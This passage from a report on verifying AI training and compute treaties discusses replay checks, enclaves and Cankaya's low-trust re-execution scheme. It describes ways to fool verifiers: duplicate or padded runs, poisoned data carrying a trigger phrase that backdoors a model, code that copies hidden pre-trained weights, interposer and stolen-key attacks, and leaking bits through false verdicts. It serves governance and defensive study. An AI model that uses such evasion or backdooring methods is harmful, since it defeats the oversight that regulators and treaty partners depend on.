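A company can also declare more work than it did. It might submit the same run twice, or pad its program with useless calculations that it never performed. A replay of the duplicate would pass, because the recorded training did take place once. The verifier therefore has to search for near-identical submissions and inspect the code for padding.

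Replay and accounting support each other. Replay tests whether the company did the work it declared, and accounting limits the computing time it could have used to construct a false record.

### Faithful training on bad data

The check compares training with an agreed procedure but can't show that the procedure was good. Suppose 100 of a customer's 100,000 examples pair a secret phrase with harmful answers. The customer hashes the whole dataset, and the provider trains on it exactly as agreed. Every block passes, even though the finished model has a backdoor.

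Similarly, if the base model already had a backdoor when the provider published its hash, the backdoored model will match that hash.

Someone therefore has to inspect the data. Baker and colleagues list several methods:

- comparing word frequencies with those of ordinary text;
- asking the provider to show where a random selection of the examples came from;
- measuring how well an existing model predicts the data;
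- having an AI model read the data for signs of manipulation.

All of these tests have weaknesses. A phrase in 0.1% of the examples would hardly change the word frequencies, and an attacker may have planted the examples in the public dataset that the provider names as their source. In Ge and colleagues' case, the regulator may not see the records, so these tests would have to run inside an enclave or another protected system.

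The training program also needs inspection if the provider writes it. In one attack that Baker and colleagues describe, the program takes finished weights hidden in the "training data" and copies them into the model. Replay gives the same result each time, although no training takes place. To prevent this, the verifier can require separate functions for the forward pass and loss, the backward pass and the update, and connect them itself. The update must then have the form

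$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1,\dots,g_i),$$

where $W_i$ are the weights at step $i$, $g_1,\dots,g_i$ are the gradients so far and $u$ is a short, simple function. If the verifier also computes the gradients with a backward pass of its own, it can concentrate on inspecting the forward pass and the loss.

AFTUNE's enclave applies the agreed optimizer to the gradients it computes, which rules out simple copying. But a provider that keeps its model design secret may have to supply the layer code itself, so the client would need someone to inspect that code.

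The agreed rule may also be too weak. A company that adds exactly the agreed noise passes even if the regulator accepted a privacy level of $\varepsilon=20$. At that level, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 500 million. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that proving a model was trained within a limit on computing operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger.

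### Enclaves between rival states

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to check each other's data centres. The provider would be a state working with its companies, and the client would be a rival state that might want to steal the weights. Both could afford far more sophisticated hardware attacks than one that uses a $159 interposer.

One option is to re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust to keep it secret. If the results match, the inspected state can argue that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computers for this purpose "a tall order". They also suspect that existing AI chips aren't secure enough against well-funded states. But they think greater access, such as inspectors inside the data centres,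 can often make up for missing technology.

Enclaves could supply the trusted computers, and Gloria Z argues for more optimism about them. Companies such as Apple and Google already use enclaves to run AI models on private data, which gives these companies commercial reasons to fix the weaknesses. An auditor could use the same attestation procedure as customers' devices. Without reading anyone's conversations, inspectors could also check that the software includes safety rules, using far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs need.

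Gloria Z regards most of the published attacks as fixable and the vendors' control of the keys as a harder problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so if the United States were under inspection, its government might pressure one of them to certify a false key, which would make an interposer unnecessary. If China were under inspection and used the same chips, it would have to worry that a hidden flaw could let American agencies copy its weights. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra make security hardware easier to examine, but examining a design doesn't establish whether the factory followed it.

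Enclaves are much more useful when a regulator checks a company in its own country than when they are used to verify a treaty. The regulator can inspect the server without warning, question the staff and prosecute fraud, whereas a state that cheats on a treaty doesn't face a regulator or a prosecutor. Installing an interposer takes technicians, who might report it, and a company that only wants to save computing time has little reason to run that risk.

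In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) proposes a more realistic standard for treaties, under which the hardware must reveal tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, but need not withstand every attack. This would work better against interposers than against stolen keys, because a key taken from another server leaves no trace on the server being inspected.

Baker and colleagues would also combine technical checks with largely independent evidence, such as power measurements, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A state that forged a passed check would then have to make all this evidence consistent with the forgery.

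### Re-execution without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a system for rival states that doesn't rely on enclaves. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals can both trust, Cankaya writes, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The proposed system therefore gives each side a small computer of its own and treats the powerful AI hardware as untrustworthy:

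1. Devices on the network cables hash the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The inspecting state receives only the hashes.
2. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected state brings the data behind them to a guarded room in its own data centre, which has no outside network connection except a few tightly controlled links.
3. Each state and a third party have a small computer in the room. Each small computer checks the hashes and passes the inputs of the recorded computation to a fast AI machine, but withholds the claimed result.
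4. The fast machine repeats the computation, and the small computer compares the new result with the claimed one.
5. The small computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

In AFTUNE, the enclave both repeats the training and compares the results, so one successful attack can produce a forged pass. In Cankaya's design, a compromised AI machine doesn't have the claimed result to copy, so it has to do the computation unless someone has secretly stored the answers on it beforehand. An attacker would also have to simultaneously defeat small computers with different hardware, software and suppliers.

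This design requires different processors to produce identical results, because otherwise they will disagree even when nobody cheats. It therefore needs bit-exact methods, which remain incomplete for training. The inspecting state could also leak information by deliberately making its computer give a wrong verdict. Each disagreement can reveal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. They would also need a procedure for telling cheating from a technical fault, since a cosmic ray can change a hash too.

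Training is harder to monitor than the use of a finished model. For a finished model, the devices can surround a group of a few hundred chips and record the text going in and out. A large training run exchanges gradients between many such groups, so the devices would have to surround the whole cluster or sample much faster connections. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%, but leaves open how to install it securely and supply it with power.

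Engineers have begun to test parts of this approach. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot in which it combines network monitoring with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking a finished model's answers, so it doesn't test whether training can be replayed. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, participants still described evidence about training as a subject for future research.
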